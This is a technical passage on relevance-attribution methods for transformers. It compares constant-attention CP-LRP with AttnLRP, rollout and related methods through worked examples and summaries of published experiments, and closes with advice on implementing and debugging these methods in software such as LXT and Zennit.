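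Treating attention weights as constants avoids several failures caused by the softmax derivative. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the relevance scores, and a logit near zero can't make them explode. In the saturated head with logits (10, 0, 0), the first token receives the full 0.9999, while AttnLRP passes on only about half of that. Tokens that carry the same information also keep their relevance despite attention self-repair. However, the scores still treat a value of zero as neutral.

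Treating the weights as constants may also reduce noise. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by 1 + 0.01·sin(1000x). The multiplier stays between 0.99 and 1.01, but near x = 1 the derivative of the output swings between about −9 and 11. Wróbel and colleagues use a constructed example of this kind to argue for dropping the part of the derivative that comes from changes in the multiplier. Real attention is less extreme in one respect, since a small change in a weight's own logit changes the weight by at most a quarter as much. Rapid swings have to come from large query and key matrices or from many layers acting together.

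*Playing the Network Backward* compares constant attention weights with the full gradient through the attention block on ViT-B/16, an image transformer. The localization score was 0.711 with constant weights and 0.624 with the full gradient. The comparison somewhat favours constant weights, because it uses settings chosen for good localization. It also tests the ordinary gradient, which double-counts relevance in products, rather than the AttnLRP rules.

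The method is also faster than Gradient×Input because its backward pass has less to compute. On film-review sentences, Ali and colleagues measured 0.012 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.017 for Gradient×Input.

Another argument for treating attention weights as constants is that a transformer's output may depend mostly on the values. You et al. cite earlier findings that transformers can perform surprisingly well when hard-coded patterns replace learned attention. This is weak support for CP-LRP, because one model's success with fixed patterns doesn't show how much another model relies on the patterns it learned.

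### Tokens that only steer attention

The drawback is clearest when a token matters only because it directs attention elsewhere. Suppose a model is given "red square" followed by a question word, and we explain the score for answering "red" minus the score for answering "square". A single head at the last position produces this difference. The value of "red" is 1, that of "square" is −1, and the question word adds nothing through its value or the residual connection. If the question word is "colour", its query gives attention logits of (3, 0, 0) for the three tokens, in order. If it is "shape", the logits are (0, 3, 0).

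| Question word | Output | Relevance of "red" | Relevance of "square" | Relevance of the question word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "colour" | 0.864 | 0.909 | −0.045 | 0 |
| "shape" | −0.864 | 0.045 | −0.909 | 0 |

Changing the question word reverses the answer, but the word receives zero relevance both times. Both attributions conserve relevance exactly, so a conservation test can't detect the omission. Comparing the two heatmaps reveals it, because the relevance moves from one object word to the other.

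The same problem occurs in real language models. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies attribution graphs, which show how a model's internal features influence each other and the output. The team's earlier graphs also held attention patterns constant. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku is given text about visits to Aunt Sally and has to predict what follows a second "Aunt". The earlier graph showed a strong link from the token "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but not why the model attended to that name.

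The researchers broke down the attention logits into interactions between query features and key features. The important heads' attention scores favored names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature on "Sally", and only in the attention logits of selected heads, the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunt names. That feature appeared to depend on information that other heads had copied from the first "Aunt". The first "Aunt" therefore helped direct attention to "Sally", but CP-LRP would give it no relevance along this route.

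The earlier graph for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended had a similar gap. It linked the letter B in the list of options to the answer "B" without showing how the model had picked out the correct option. Kamath and colleagues say that for many prompts this missing information made the graphs useless. The omission should matter most in tasks like these, where the main difficulty is finding the right token, and less in sentiment classification, where words such as "best" supply evidence directly.

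In cross-attention, the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another, so CP-LRP assigns no relevance to any of the query sequence through that layer. In a translation model, the words already translated would receive no relevance for helping determine which source word the model attends to next, though they could still receive relevance through other layers.

### The experiments of Ali and colleagues

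The original evidence for CP-LRP comes from nine classification tasks. Seven use text: two sets of film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB), three sets of tweets labelled for sentiment, emotion or hate, and two sets of dialogue. In the other two, a graph transformer learns to recognise handwritten digits divided into patches (MNIST) or to predict whether molecules inhibit an enzyme (BACE).

Ali and colleagues first checked conservation on SST-2 and MNIST by plotting the sum of each attribution, including the relevance of the positional encodings, against the model's output score. When they treated the attention weights and the LayerNorm divisor as constants, the points lay close to the diagonal. The team attributed the small deviations mainly to biases. With Gradient×Input, the sums tracked the output much less closely, and on MNIST they were almost anticorrelated with it.

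They then ran two perturbation tests. The activation test starts with every word replaced by an "unknown" token and restores the words from most to least relevant. The score is the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, so higher is better. The pruning test removes words in order of increasing absolute relevance and measures the squared change in the model's logits, so lower is better. The graph tasks add and remove nodes in the same way.

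| Method | SST-2, activation | IMDB, activation | Tweet emotions, activation | SST-2, pruning | MNIST, pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.516 | 3.97 | 69.82 |
| Attention rollout | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.554 | 2.43 | 115.2 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.821 | 0.872 | 0.675 | 2.26 | 59.81 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.652 | 2.10 | 18.06 |
| Constant attention weights only | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.675 | 2.02 | 18.03 |
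| Constant LayerNorm divisor only | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.735 | 1.78 | 17.55 |
| Both | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.750 | 1.56 | 17.49 |

Combining both rules gave the best result on every task in both tests, but most of the improvement came from the LayerNorm rule. In the activation test, the LayerNorm rule alone achieved between 79% and 98% of the combined gain over Gradient×Input, depending on the task. Holding the attention weights constant without the LayerNorm rule lowered the score on IMDB and BACE. With the LayerNorm rule in place, holding them constant added between 0.001 and 0.015 to the score. The main exception is SST-2 pruning, where the attention rule accounts for about two fifths of the combined gain.

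These results are strong evidence for repairing LayerNorm and modest evidence for holding attention weights constant. The version with only the LayerNorm repair sends an ordinary gradient through attention, so the experiment doesn't compare constant weights with a more careful softmax rule. The text tasks also suit CP-LRP, because individual words carry much of the evidence for sentiment or emotion.

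Ali and colleagues also used the method to look for bias in DistilBERT, a smaller version of the language model BERT, after training it for sentiment classification. They explained the difference between the positive and negative scores and ranked the names in film reviews by relevance. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. Names such as "lee" and "barry" pushed the score most strongly towards positive, and "chan" and "castro" were among those that pushed it towards negative. Because the method treats attention weights as constants, these relevance scores cover only what a name contributes through the value path and miss any effect a name had by shifting attention among the other words.

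### Later methods that make the same choice

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) introduces ALTI-Logit, a method for language models that also holds attention weights and normalisation divisors constant. Because of the residual connections, the final vector at the last position is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the attention and feed-forward layers at that position. Each layer's output therefore adds its own amount to a word's logit. With constant attention weights, the amount from an attention layer can be split further into one part for each position it attended to.

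In later layers, the vector at a position contains information from several tokens. ALTI-Logit estimates what proportion of each vector came from each vector in the layer below, then multiplies the matrices of proportions across layers to trace each vector back to the input tokens. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, two intermediate vectors add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The token "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so it receives 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6, and the other tokens in the two vectors receive the remaining 8.

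ALTI-Logit divides a vector's contribution among tokens in the same proportions whichever word's logit we explain. A token that makes up half of a vector receives half of the vector's contribution, even if the part that raised the logit came from another token. CP-LRP avoids this problem by following individual entries of the vectors. As Arras and colleagues explain, ALTI-Logit also leaves the relevance of feed-forward outputs with the feed-forward layers, so the token scores add up to the logit only together with the feed-forward scores and biases.

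Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the method gave high ranks to the words that determine a grammatical choice, such as the subject that makes a verb singular. The method did better than gradient and word-removal methods. A simpler version without the mixing step did about as well, except when the decisive word was far from the prediction. Arras and colleagues later found that some of the subject labels in this test were wrong, so the exact scores are unreliable.

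Several methods from 2026 still hold the weights constant. Wróbel and colleagues compute the linear map L(X) for 50 slightly rotated and noisy copies of an image, rotate the results back and average them. Each copy has its own attention pattern, so the average reflects some variation in attention, but it doesn't assign relevance to queries or keys. In the game defined in *Playing the Network Backward*, the attention weights are fixed probabilities for choosing the next token on the route back to the input, and every route passes through the values. *DifFRACT* also holds the weights constant in its attribution graphs for an image generator, and leaves the causes of the attention pattern to future work as a harder problem.

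### Attention rollout and gradient-weighted attention

Attention rollout also takes the attention weights as given, but it discards the values. In the form that You and colleagues give, it starts from the identity matrix and multiplies the attention matrices from the first layer to the last:

Ã⁽ˡ⁾ = A⁽ˡ⁾ Ã⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾

Attention rollout estimates how much each position attends to each input token, directly or through intermediate positions. Its formula doesn't include the output score, so it gives the same heatmap for every class. It also can't produce negative scores.

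Chefer, Gur and Wolf proposed two methods in 2021 that make attention maps specific to a class. Ali and colleagues tested the simpler one as "Generic Attention Explainability". It multiplies each attention weight by the derivative of the output score with respect to that weight, sets negative results to zero and averages over the heads of a layer. It then combines the layers by matrix multiplication. The other method multiplies the derivative by a relevance score from LRP instead of the attention weight.

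The table applies these ideas to the worked head, leaving out residual connections.

| Token | CP-LRP | Rollout | Gradient-weighted attention | Fall in output when the token is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.665 | 0.665 | 0.844 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.245 | 0 | −0.186 |
| 3 | −0.090 | 0.090 | 0 | −0.156 |

Rollout gives the second token almost a quarter of the total, although its value is zero, and makes the third token appear to support an output that it lowers. Gradient weighting partly corrects both errors. The derivative with respect to an attention weight depends on the token's value, so within a single head, the weight times its gradient equals the CP-LRP score before negative values are set to zero.

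When the method combines layers, it keeps only one number for each pair of positions. It doesn't record which entries of the value vector carried the information, so it can't account for whether the next layer used those entries. Each layer's map also contains its own derivative of the output score. If we double the output score, every derivative doubles, and a path through two attention layers counts four times as much. The results therefore can't be shares of the score. Ali and colleagues found that neither this method nor rollout conserved relevance on SST-2.

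In their perturbation tests, rollout was only slightly better than a random order on most text tasks in the activation test. In the pruning test on MNIST, its error was 115.2, much worse than the 69.8 for a random order. Gradient-weighted attention did better than rollout on every task in the activation test, but CP-LRP with the LayerNorm repair beat both methods throughout. Rollout also requires that every token can attend to every other, and Nishankar and colleagues describe it as undefined for image transformers that restrict attention to local windows. CP-LRP needs only a weighted sum of values, so it applies to those models too.

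## Sending relevance through the attention weights

CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants, so it assigns no relevance to a token that affects the output only by directing attention. AttnLRP can assign relevance to such a token because it sends half of each head's relevance through the attention weights to the queries and keys.

### The procedure

In the formulas below, position j attends to position i, p indexes the entries of a value vector, and r indexes the entries of a query or key. Z_ji is the attention logit. The formulas leave out the small ε that stabilises each denominator.

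Relevance enters the head at its output O. Achtibat and colleagues divide it equally between the two factors of O = AV:

R(A_ji) = Σ_p (A_ji V_ip / 2O_jp) · R(O_jp)

R(V_ip) = Σ_j (A_ji V_ip / 2O_jp) · R(O_jp)

The second formula is exactly half of the CP-LRP rule. The softmax rule then converts the relevance of the weights into relevance of the logits:

R(Z_ji) = Z_ji (R(A_ji) − A_ji Σ_k R(A_jk))

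Each logit is itself a sum of products, Z_ji = Σ_r Q_jr K_ir/√d_k, so the equal split applies again:

R(Q_jr) = Σ_i (Q_jr K_ir / (2√d_k Z_ji)) · R(Z_ji)

R(K_ir) = Σ_j (Q_jr K_ir / (2√d_k Z_ji)) · R(Z_ji)

Finally, the ε-rule carries the relevance of the queries, keys and values through their learned matrices to the token vectors. A token can therefore receive relevance for supplying information, for attracting attention, and for directing attention to other tokens.

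### One unit of relevance in a small head

With the question word "colour", the head used to answer questions about "red square" has logits (3, 0, 0), values (1, −1, 0) and output 0.864. Suppose one unit of relevance arrives at that output.

The first split sends 0.526 to the weight on "red" and −0.026 to the weight on "square", and the same amounts to their values. Of the total of 0.5 on the weights, the softmax rule passes 0.214 to the logit of "red". The other two logits are zero and receive nothing, so 0.286 stays in the remainder. The last split divides the 0.214 between the query of "colour" and the key of "red".

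| Recipient | Through its value | Through its key | Through its query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | 0.526 | 0.107 | – | 0.633 |
| "square" | −0.026 | 0 | – | −0.026 |
| "colour" | 0 | 0 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| Softmax remainder | – | – | – | 0.286 |

If the relevance starts from the actual score of 0.864, the question word receives 0.093. When the question word is "shape", the score is −0.864 and the word receives −0.093. The word's relevance has the same sign as the score in both cases, whereas CP-LRP gave it zero both times.

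The size of the score is less convincing, because the question word controls the whole output but receives 11% of the relevance. If the query were zero, all the logits would be zero and the output would fall to 0. The question word's share also shrinks as the head focuses more sharply. When the logit of "red" rises from 1 to 6, the output rises from 0.36 to 0.99, but the question word's share falls from 25% to 1%. This is the saturation problem of the softmax, and it makes a small query score weak evidence that the query didn't matter.

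### Two arguments for the equal split

Achtibat and colleagues derive the equal split from Shapley values and from a Taylor expansion. The Shapley derivation, described earlier for products in general, replaces a missing factor with zero, which makes the factors interchangeable.

The Taylor argument starts from the expansion of f = x₁x₂…x_N at the actual inputs. The derivative with respect to x_i is the product of the other factors, so each linear term x_i · ∂f/∂x_i equals f. The N linear terms add up to Nf, so the remainder must be −(N − 1)f for the total to equal f. Dropping the remainder and rescaling the linear terms to sum to f gives each factor f/N, as does sharing the remainder equally among the factors. For 3 × 4, the linear terms are both 12, the remainder is −12, and each factor gets 6.

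The remainder absorbs relevance in the softmax rule, but not here. Achtibat and colleagues justify the difference on the grounds that a product is zero when its inputs are zero, whereas a softmax with zero inputs still produces attention. That is a good reason not to assign relevance to a constant, but it doesn't justify splitting relevance equally between the two factors.

A different reference point leads to a different split. Suppose a = 3 is a value and b = 4 is the weight on it, ignoring that real attention weights can't exceed 1. If we expand ab around the point where a is 0 and b keeps its actual value, the linear term for a is 12, the term for b is 0, and there is no remainder. This split is the one the CP-LRP rule uses. The Taylor argument therefore supports both methods, and the choice between them depends on what we regard as the neutral state of a head.

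Zero is also an odd baseline for attention weights, because the weights of a head always sum to one. Uniform attention would be more natural. For example, a head with logits (3, 0, 0) and values (1, 0, 0) outputs 0.909. With uniform attention it would output 0.333, and with values of zero it would output 0 whatever the attention. Under these baselines, the Shapley values are 0.621 for the values and 0.288 for the attention pattern, so the pattern would receive 32% of the relevance in this head instead of half.

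### Which steps conserve relevance

Both matrix products conserve relevance, apart from the small amount that ε absorbs. Achtibat and colleagues prove this by showing that the relevance of each factor sums to half of the incoming total. The softmax step between the two products does not conserve relevance.

We can calculate the loss for a single query with logits x_i, scalar values v_i and output o. The weights receive R(o)/2. Substituting their relevance into the softmax rule shows that the logits receive a total of

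R(o) · Cov(x, v) / (2o)

where the covariance uses the attention weights as probabilities. The step conserves relevance only if the covariance happens to equal the output. In the "colour" head, the covariance is 0.371 and the output is 0.864, so less than half of the weights' relevance gets through.

The remainder doesn't always reduce the total. With logits (2, 0) and values (1, −5), the output is 0.285 and the covariance is 1.26. Half a unit of relevance enters the softmax step and 2.21 units leave it, so the remainder is −1.71. Totals this large arise when the weighted values nearly cancel. If tokens with high logits have low values, the covariance is negative, and the logits receive negative total relevance from a positive output.

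Several papers describe conservation loosely. You et al. write that the product and softmax rules together "conserve relevance locally". *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026), which uses AttnLRP as a baseline for explaining a model that reasons about images, says the rule preserves total relevance across layers. Nishankar et al. say the rules preserve conservation inside a transformer block, although their own ablation showed a large loss at the softmax. These statements are true only if the remainder counts as a recipient of relevance, as a bias does.

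### What scores for queries and keys add

In exchange for this loss, AttnLRP can help explain why the model attended where it did. Before the final split, the logit scores R(Z_ji) form a table with one entry per pair of positions, showing which matches between tokens affected the output. In the Aunt Sally example, the first "Aunt" could receive relevance for helping to direct attention to "Sally". CP-LRP cannot assign relevance for that role.

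The same backward pass also gives a relevance score to every internal neuron, including the entries of queries and keys. Achtibat and colleagues use these scores to find neurons worth studying. They then collect the texts that activate a neuron most strongly and run AttnLRP again from the neuron's activation to highlight the tokens responsible for it.

They tried this on Phi-1.5, a small language model. Given "The ice bear lives in the", the model predicts "Arctic". Excluding the first three layers, the most relevant neurons were mostly in the middle of the network. One in layer 17 stood out. The texts that activated it most were about cold temperatures, and when active, it directly raised the scores of words such as "freezing" and "Arctic".

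The team then changed the neurons' activations to test their influence. They switched off the cold neuron and strongly amplified one that AttnLRP had ranked highly for the prediction "sweets" in a sentence about children and sugar. In the model's output, ice bears now lived in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". Amplifying a neuron associated with dryness changed the prediction to "desert".

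These interventions confirm that a high-ranked neuron can have a strong effect, but there are few examples, and Achtibat and colleagues didn't compare the ranking with a simpler one, such as ranking by activation. The interventions also don't show that query and key relevance was necessary, because all three neurons are in feed-forward layers, to which CP-LRP also assigns relevance. The team left the study of query and key layers, which only AttnLRP can attribute, to future work.

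*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that learns a ranking of a model's components by training. Each training step chooses a random number of components to keep, largely replaces the activations of the others with those from a different input, and adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. On a benchmark for locating the components and connections behind a behaviour, the learned ranking outperformed every baseline in the paper, including AttnLRP.

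The learned method has an advantage in this comparison because it trains on an objective close to the one the benchmark measures. However, it needs a set of examples and produces one ranking for a whole task. AttnLRP ranks the neurons for a single prediction in one backward pass, so it is better suited to suggesting neurons to test than to establishing which ones matter.

### The order of multiplication changes the attribution

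You et al. object that the equal split violates implementation invariance. Their example is y = x₁x₂x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so y = 24. A network that computes (x₁x₂)x₃ gives 12 to x₃ and 12 to the product x₁x₂, so x₁ and x₂ get 6 each. A network that computes x₁(x₂x₃) gives 12 to x₁ instead.

| Method | x₁ = 2 | x₂ = 3 | x₃ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal splits on (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal splits on x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
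| One split among three factors | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Both bracketings conserve relevance exactly, but they give different attributions because an input loses half of its relevance at every product it passes through. In (x₁x₂)x₃, x₁ passes through two products and x₃ through one.

The same halving happens at each product in an attention head. If ε is negligible, AttnLRP on a single head equals Gradient×Input with the values' scores multiplied by a half and the queries' and keys' scores by a quarter, because the values pass through one product and the queries and keys through two. Where the multiplications occur therefore partly determines how much relevance a token gets for influencing the attention weights, compared with supplying information.

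You et al. tested the effect with linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. The head's output is then QKᵀV, which a network can compute as (QKᵀ)V or Q(KᵀV). In the first order, AttnLRP halves the scores of the values and quarters those of the queries and keys. In the second, it halves the scores of the queries and quarters the rest. The team built one network for each order, with the same weights, and trained them to recognise handwritten digits from 196 pixels. Both reached 85% accuracy.

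The two networks compute the same function, but their AttnLRP attributions had a correlation of only 0.79. The team also tested integrated gradients. This method averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input to the actual one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs. It depends only on the function, and its attributions for the two networks had a correlation of 1.0. With a baseline of zero, it also gives (8, 8, 8) in the three-factor example.

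The proof is sound, and the experiment shows that the violation can noticeably change attributions in a trained network. The two networks differ only in the placement of brackets, so their different attributions are hard to defend as explanations of different computations.

A stronger defence of AttnLRP is that a trained softmax head fixes the order of operations. The softmax needs a whole row of QKᵀ before any value vector enters the calculation, so the multiplications can't be regrouped. Merging the query and key matrices doesn't change how relevance is split, because with negligible ε and no biases, the linear rules give the same result however fixed matrices are grouped. You et al. acknowledge that the softmax prevents a direct test, and they conclude only that standard attention may also violate the requirement. Their result is therefore weak evidence about token rankings in an ordinary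 softmax transformer.

The problem still affects some models in use. EfficientViT, an image transformer, replaces softmax attention with a linear product, so the multiplications can be done in more than one order. Mixture-of-experts models such as Mixtral 8x7b multiply each expert's output by a routing weight, and the expert already contains a gated product. Multiplying one factor of that product by the routing weight instead would leave the output unchanged but cut the routing weight's share of the relevance from a half to a quarter. All these factors come from the same token, so the change mainly affects how relevance is spread over that token's entries and how much the routing softmax absorbs.

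Integrated gradients also shows that a method can pass the implementation invariance test and still poorly estimate what happens when a feature is removed. Its attributions agreed perfectly between the two linear-attention networks, but their correlation with leave-one-out scores was −0.37. AttnLRP's correlations with leave-one-out were also poor, at 0.07 for one network and −0.07 for the other. The negative signs may be artifacts, because You et al. rescaled each attribution to sum to one before comparing it, which reverses every score if the original sum is negative.

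### Treating attention as one unit

You et al. suggest, but don't develop, a single rule for a larger attention block, just as users merge batch normalisation into a convolution before running LRP. For linear attention, the existing rule for products is nearly enough. Each output is a sum of terms Q_jr K_ir V_ip, and giving each factor a third of a term's relevance produces the same attribution for either order of multiplication. This doesn't work for softmax attention because the head's output isn't a sum of products of queries, keys and values.

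Much recent work instead defines rules for smaller units. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) argues for defining LRP rules for elementary tensor operations because designers can invent any number of module types. Nishankar and colleagues reduce attention to four kinds of operation: linear maps, products of two computed signals, normalisation or gating, and rearrangement of entries. They prove that if each step conserves relevance, the whole network does too. Using smaller units makes it much easier to support new models, but the attributions still depend on how a network arranges its operations. For example, the two bracketings of x₁x₂x₃ use the same kind of operation and the same conserving rule, yet they produce different attributions.

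Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, do treat attention as one unit. For each head, they apply integrated gradients to the whole map from the token vectors to the head's output at one position, so they don't need separate rules for the softmax and the matrix products. Integrated gradients explains a single number, and they use the length of the change in the head's output as the inputs move from the baseline to their actual values. The tokens' contributions add up to that length, apart from numerical error. The method doesn't leave the remainder that the softmax rule does, because it follows the whole path instead of relying on a linear approximation at one point.

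The team treats the rest of the layer, from the head outputs to the next layer's token vector, as a second unit and handles it in the same way. They rescale each set of contributions to sum to one, multiply the two sets and add the results over the heads. This gives each input token's share of the layer's output at a given position.

To check the result, they compared it with integrated gradients applied to the entire layer at once, using BERT-base and 1,700 sentences. The closest match, with an average Euclidean distance of 0.214 between the two sets of shares, used a baseline in which every token vector equals the vector of the position being explained, which makes attention uniform at the start of the path. The remaining difference shows that it still matters where the boundaries between units are placed. Integrated gradients gives the same result regardless of how the operations inside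 a unit are arranged, but treating attention and the rest of the layer as two units gives a different result from treating them as one.

The method is also narrower in scope than AttnLRP. It measures how much each token changes another token's vector, not whether the change raises or lowers a class score, and the experiments analyse one layer at a time. It also takes a lot of computation, because each unit and head typically needs gradients at 32 points along the path, so Suzuki and colleagues tested only BERT-base. They did not compare the contributions with leave-one-out scores, so their results don't show whether treating attention as one unit makes an attribution more faithful.

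## Implementing the rules and finding errors

Integrated gradients needs a backward pass for every point it samples between the baseline and the input, but CP-LRP and AttnLRP need only one to explain a prediction. Libraries such as PyTorch can run this pass with their built-in automatic differentiation. PyTorch records the operations of the forward pass and applies the chain rule to them in reverse. Its detach function returns a value unchanged but makes PyTorch treat it as a constant, so detaching a term alters the gradients without changing the model's outputs. If we detach the right terms, each activation multiplied by its altered gradient equals its LRP relevance.

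### The modified forward pass

Four changes cover the layers where Gradient×Input gives the wrong result:

```
# Constant attention weights (CP-LRP)
O = detach(A) @ V

# Constant normalisation divisor (both methods)
y = scale * (x - mean(x)) / detach(sqrt(var(x) + eps)) + shift

# Half of the relevance to each factor (AttnLRP)
y = 0.5*a*b + detach(0.5*a*b)

# Identity rule for an activation function g (both methods)
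y = x * detach(g(x) / x)      # set y = 0 where x = 0
```

AttnLRP uses the third change for the two matrix products in attention and for gated feed-forward layers. Linear layers and residual additions need no change, because Gradient×Input already applies the basic rule there. The softmax needs no change either, because AttnLRP's rule for it is the same as Gradient×Input.

Arras and colleagues prove that each change reproduces its LRP rule. For the product, let f be the score we explain and y = ab:

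1. By definition, R(y) = y · ∂f/∂y.
2. The detached half has no derivative, so ∂f/∂a = 0.5b · ∂f/∂y.
3. Therefore R(a) = a · ∂f/∂a = 0.5ab · ∂f/∂y = 0.5R(y), and the same holds for b.

With a = 3, b = 4 and a relevance of 12, the gradients with respect to a and b are 2 and 1.5 instead of 4 and 3, so each factor receives 6.

The activation rule similarly replaces the slope of the activation function g at x with g(x)/x, the slope of the line from the origin to (x, g(x)). For GELU at x = −1, this changes the gradient from −0.083 to 0.159, so the relevance keeps its sign.

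The same technique can implement the z+-rule. If z is a neuron's value and p is the sum of its positive contributions, the modified output is p · detach(z/p). For the neuron with contributions 2, −2 and 1, the detached factor is 1/3, and the inputs receive 0.67, 0 and 0.33, as before.

The modified gradient also avoids the division at each linear layer, so it doesn't need the stabilising ε that explicit propagation uses. Arras and colleagues timed both approaches for AttnLRP, using its developers' library, LXT, for the explicit version. Across 1,000 sentences, modified gradients were faster by a median factor of 1.83 to 1.98 for BERT-base and 1.54 to 1.61 for Llama-3.2-1B, depending on the graphics processor.

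### Choosing software

Zennit is an explicit library, meaning it computes LRP messages directly at each layer. Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* explains that it does this by replacing the gradients of PyTorch modules, which are packaged layers such as convolutions. Zennit includes ready-made composite recipes for convolutional networks and can automatically merge batch normalisation in the standard PyTorch versions of VGG and ResNet. Zennit's *Issues* page lists a bug from August 2023 in which this merging loses the relevance of biases, so the relevance sums from a merged network need checking.

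Zennit's *Getting started* warns that the library works only on models made entirely of PyTorch modules, including the activation functions. Many transformers multiply attention weights by values in ordinary code, where Zennit can't attach a rule. Any layer without a rule keeps its usual gradient, so Zennit still produces a heatmap and the omission is easy to overlook.

LXT comes in two versions. The explicit version replaces every operation whose gradient differs from its LRP rule, including the additions in residual connections. LXT's *Quickstart for the Mathematical Explicit Version* recommends it for debugging and for understanding the method, and provides modified code for models such as T5 and Mixtral 8x7b. The other version modifies gradients by replacing a few functions in a model's existing code, and is the only one still maintained.

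In the explicit version, the stored gradient is the relevance, whereas in the modified-gradient version the user must multiply the gradient by the activation to get the relevance. Code copied from one version to the other can therefore run without an error and produce wrong scores.

LXT's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers* marks support for Qwen 3 as experimental because the model's attributions are skewed towards the first token. The developers tested LXT 2.1 with one release of Hugging Face's Transformers library, and later releases can break the patches. They describe LRP as patented technology that is free only for personal and scientific use.

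*Always Keep Your Promises* introduced DynamicLRP in December 2025, which removes the need to write a patch for each model. It has rules for 47 elementary operations and applies them to the computation graph that PyTorch records for differentiation. PyTorch discards the inputs of an addition because the derivative doesn't depend on them, but an LRP rule needs their values. DynamicLRP therefore postpones the step, follows the graph towards the input until it finds a stored value, and recomputes the missing inputs from there.

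These rules covered 99.99% of the 31,465 operations in 15 models for images, text and speech, with no model-specific code. But an operation counts as covered if it has a rule, even if that rule attributes relevance misleadingly. For an addition c = a + b, DynamicLRP divides relevance in proportion to the absolute values of a and b. With a = 3 and b = −2.9, each receives about half, whereas splitting by contribution gives them 30 and −29 times the relevance of c. Using absolute values keeps the relevance from growing this large, but it makes b appear to support the sum when b actually cancels most of a.

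DynamicLRP's speed and memory use depend on the model. On the image transformer ViT-B/16, it was faster than AttnLRP (9.7 iterations per second vs. 6.0) but had higher peak memory use (1.6 GB vs. 0.96 GB). On VGG-16, it was slower than Zennit (21.8 iterations per second vs. 29.4) and again used more memory.

autoLRP, a 2026 package by Waleed Alasad, also works on the computation graph and has settings for both CP-LRP and AttnLRP. It reports an error if any operation lacks a rule, which is safer than leaving the ordinary gradient in place.

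| Software | Where it applies the rules | Models | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zennit | PyTorch modules | Mainly convolutional networks | Ignores code outside modules |
| LXT | Modified forward pass | LLaMA 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2 and 3, BERT, GPT-2, vision transformers | Each model family needs a patch |
| DynamicLRP | Computation graph | 15 tested models, including VGG-16, Llama 3.2, Whisper and Mamba | Uses more memory than Zennit or AttnLRP in its own tests |
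| autoLRP | Computation graph | Examples for VGG-16, ViT-B/16, BERT and GPT-2 | Early release (0.2.0) |

Modified gradients are the simplest choice for a transformer that LXT supports, because a user can read the few changed lines and test them separately. The graph-based tools are more useful for an unfamiliar architecture, as long as the user checks which rule the tool applies to each operation.

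### Checking an implementation

The first check is to run the same input through the original and modified models and compare the outputs, which should agree up to rounding. Dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero during training, must be off. LXT's *Quickstart* puts the model in training mode to save memory by recomputing activations, so LXT's patch sets the dropout rate to zero. Matching outputs don't prove that the gradients are right, because detaching the wrong term changes the gradients but not the outputs.

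The next check compares relevance sums layer by layer. The sum at each block's input is calculated by multiplying every activation by its gradient and adding the results over all tokens and vector entries. It must include everything that enters the block, since one branch of a residual connection carries only part of the relevance. In a model with learned positional encodings, this includes the positional part, which Bakish and colleagues identify as a source of missing relevance.

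Testing CP-LRP first helps, even if the goal is to use AttnLRP. CP-LRP should keep the total relevance constant apart from biases, so a sudden change points to the faulty layer. AttnLRP changes the total at every softmax even when the code is correct, so we can instead check that the attention weights and the values each receive half of the relevance of the head's output.

The relevances should also sum to the score being explained. With modified gradients, the backward pass starts from 1, but in LXT's explicit version it starts from the score itself. Swapping these starting values makes the relevances for a score of 12 sum to 144 with modified gradients, or to 1 in the explicit version.

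If the sums still disagree, biases may have absorbed the difference. We can test this by running a copy of the model forward and backward with every bias set to zero, including the learned shifts in the normalisation layers. The copy's predictions may be useless, but under CP-LRP its relevances should sum to its own output score. Any remaining gap comes from rounding or a bug. AttnLRP can still show a gap, because the softmax remainder is not a parameter we can set to zero.

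Zennit has an option that ignores biases only while it computes relevance. Suppose a neuron has input contributions of 1 and 3, a bias of 1 and a relevance of 5. Its inputs normally receive 1 and 3, but with this option they receive 1.25 and 3.75. These add up to 5 only because the option changes the attribution, so it is not a substitute for testing a copy of the network without biases.

Rounding is the next possible cause. Large models often use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which rounding can change a value by up to about 0.4%. If relevances of 1000 and −980 sum to a score of 20, a 0.4% error in the first is 4, or a fifth of the score. LXT therefore converts the products to 32-bit numbers before adding them, although this can't undo earlier rounding. Running a short input in 64-bit precision separates the two causes, because rounding errors almost disappear and bugs remain. Rounding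 is less likely to explain a poor ranking of tokens, since Arras and colleagues found that precision had almost no effect on their accuracy measures.

Fused attention kernels, such as FlashAttention, can also bypass the modified code because they compute the logits, softmax and weighted sum in a single operation. If a patch changes the separate matrix products but the model calls a fused kernel, the outputs are still correct, but the gradients are the ordinary ones. If switching between CP-LRP and AttnLRP doesn't change the attributions, the model probably isn't running the patched attention code.

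One solution is to load the model with its slower, unfused attention code, as LXT does for GPT-2. For AttnLRP, LXT can also keep the fused kernel and halve the gradients of the queries, the keys and the kernel's output, which reproduces the equal split. For CP-LRP, detaching the queries and keys before the kernel has the same effect as detaching the attention weights, because the weights depend on no other computed values.

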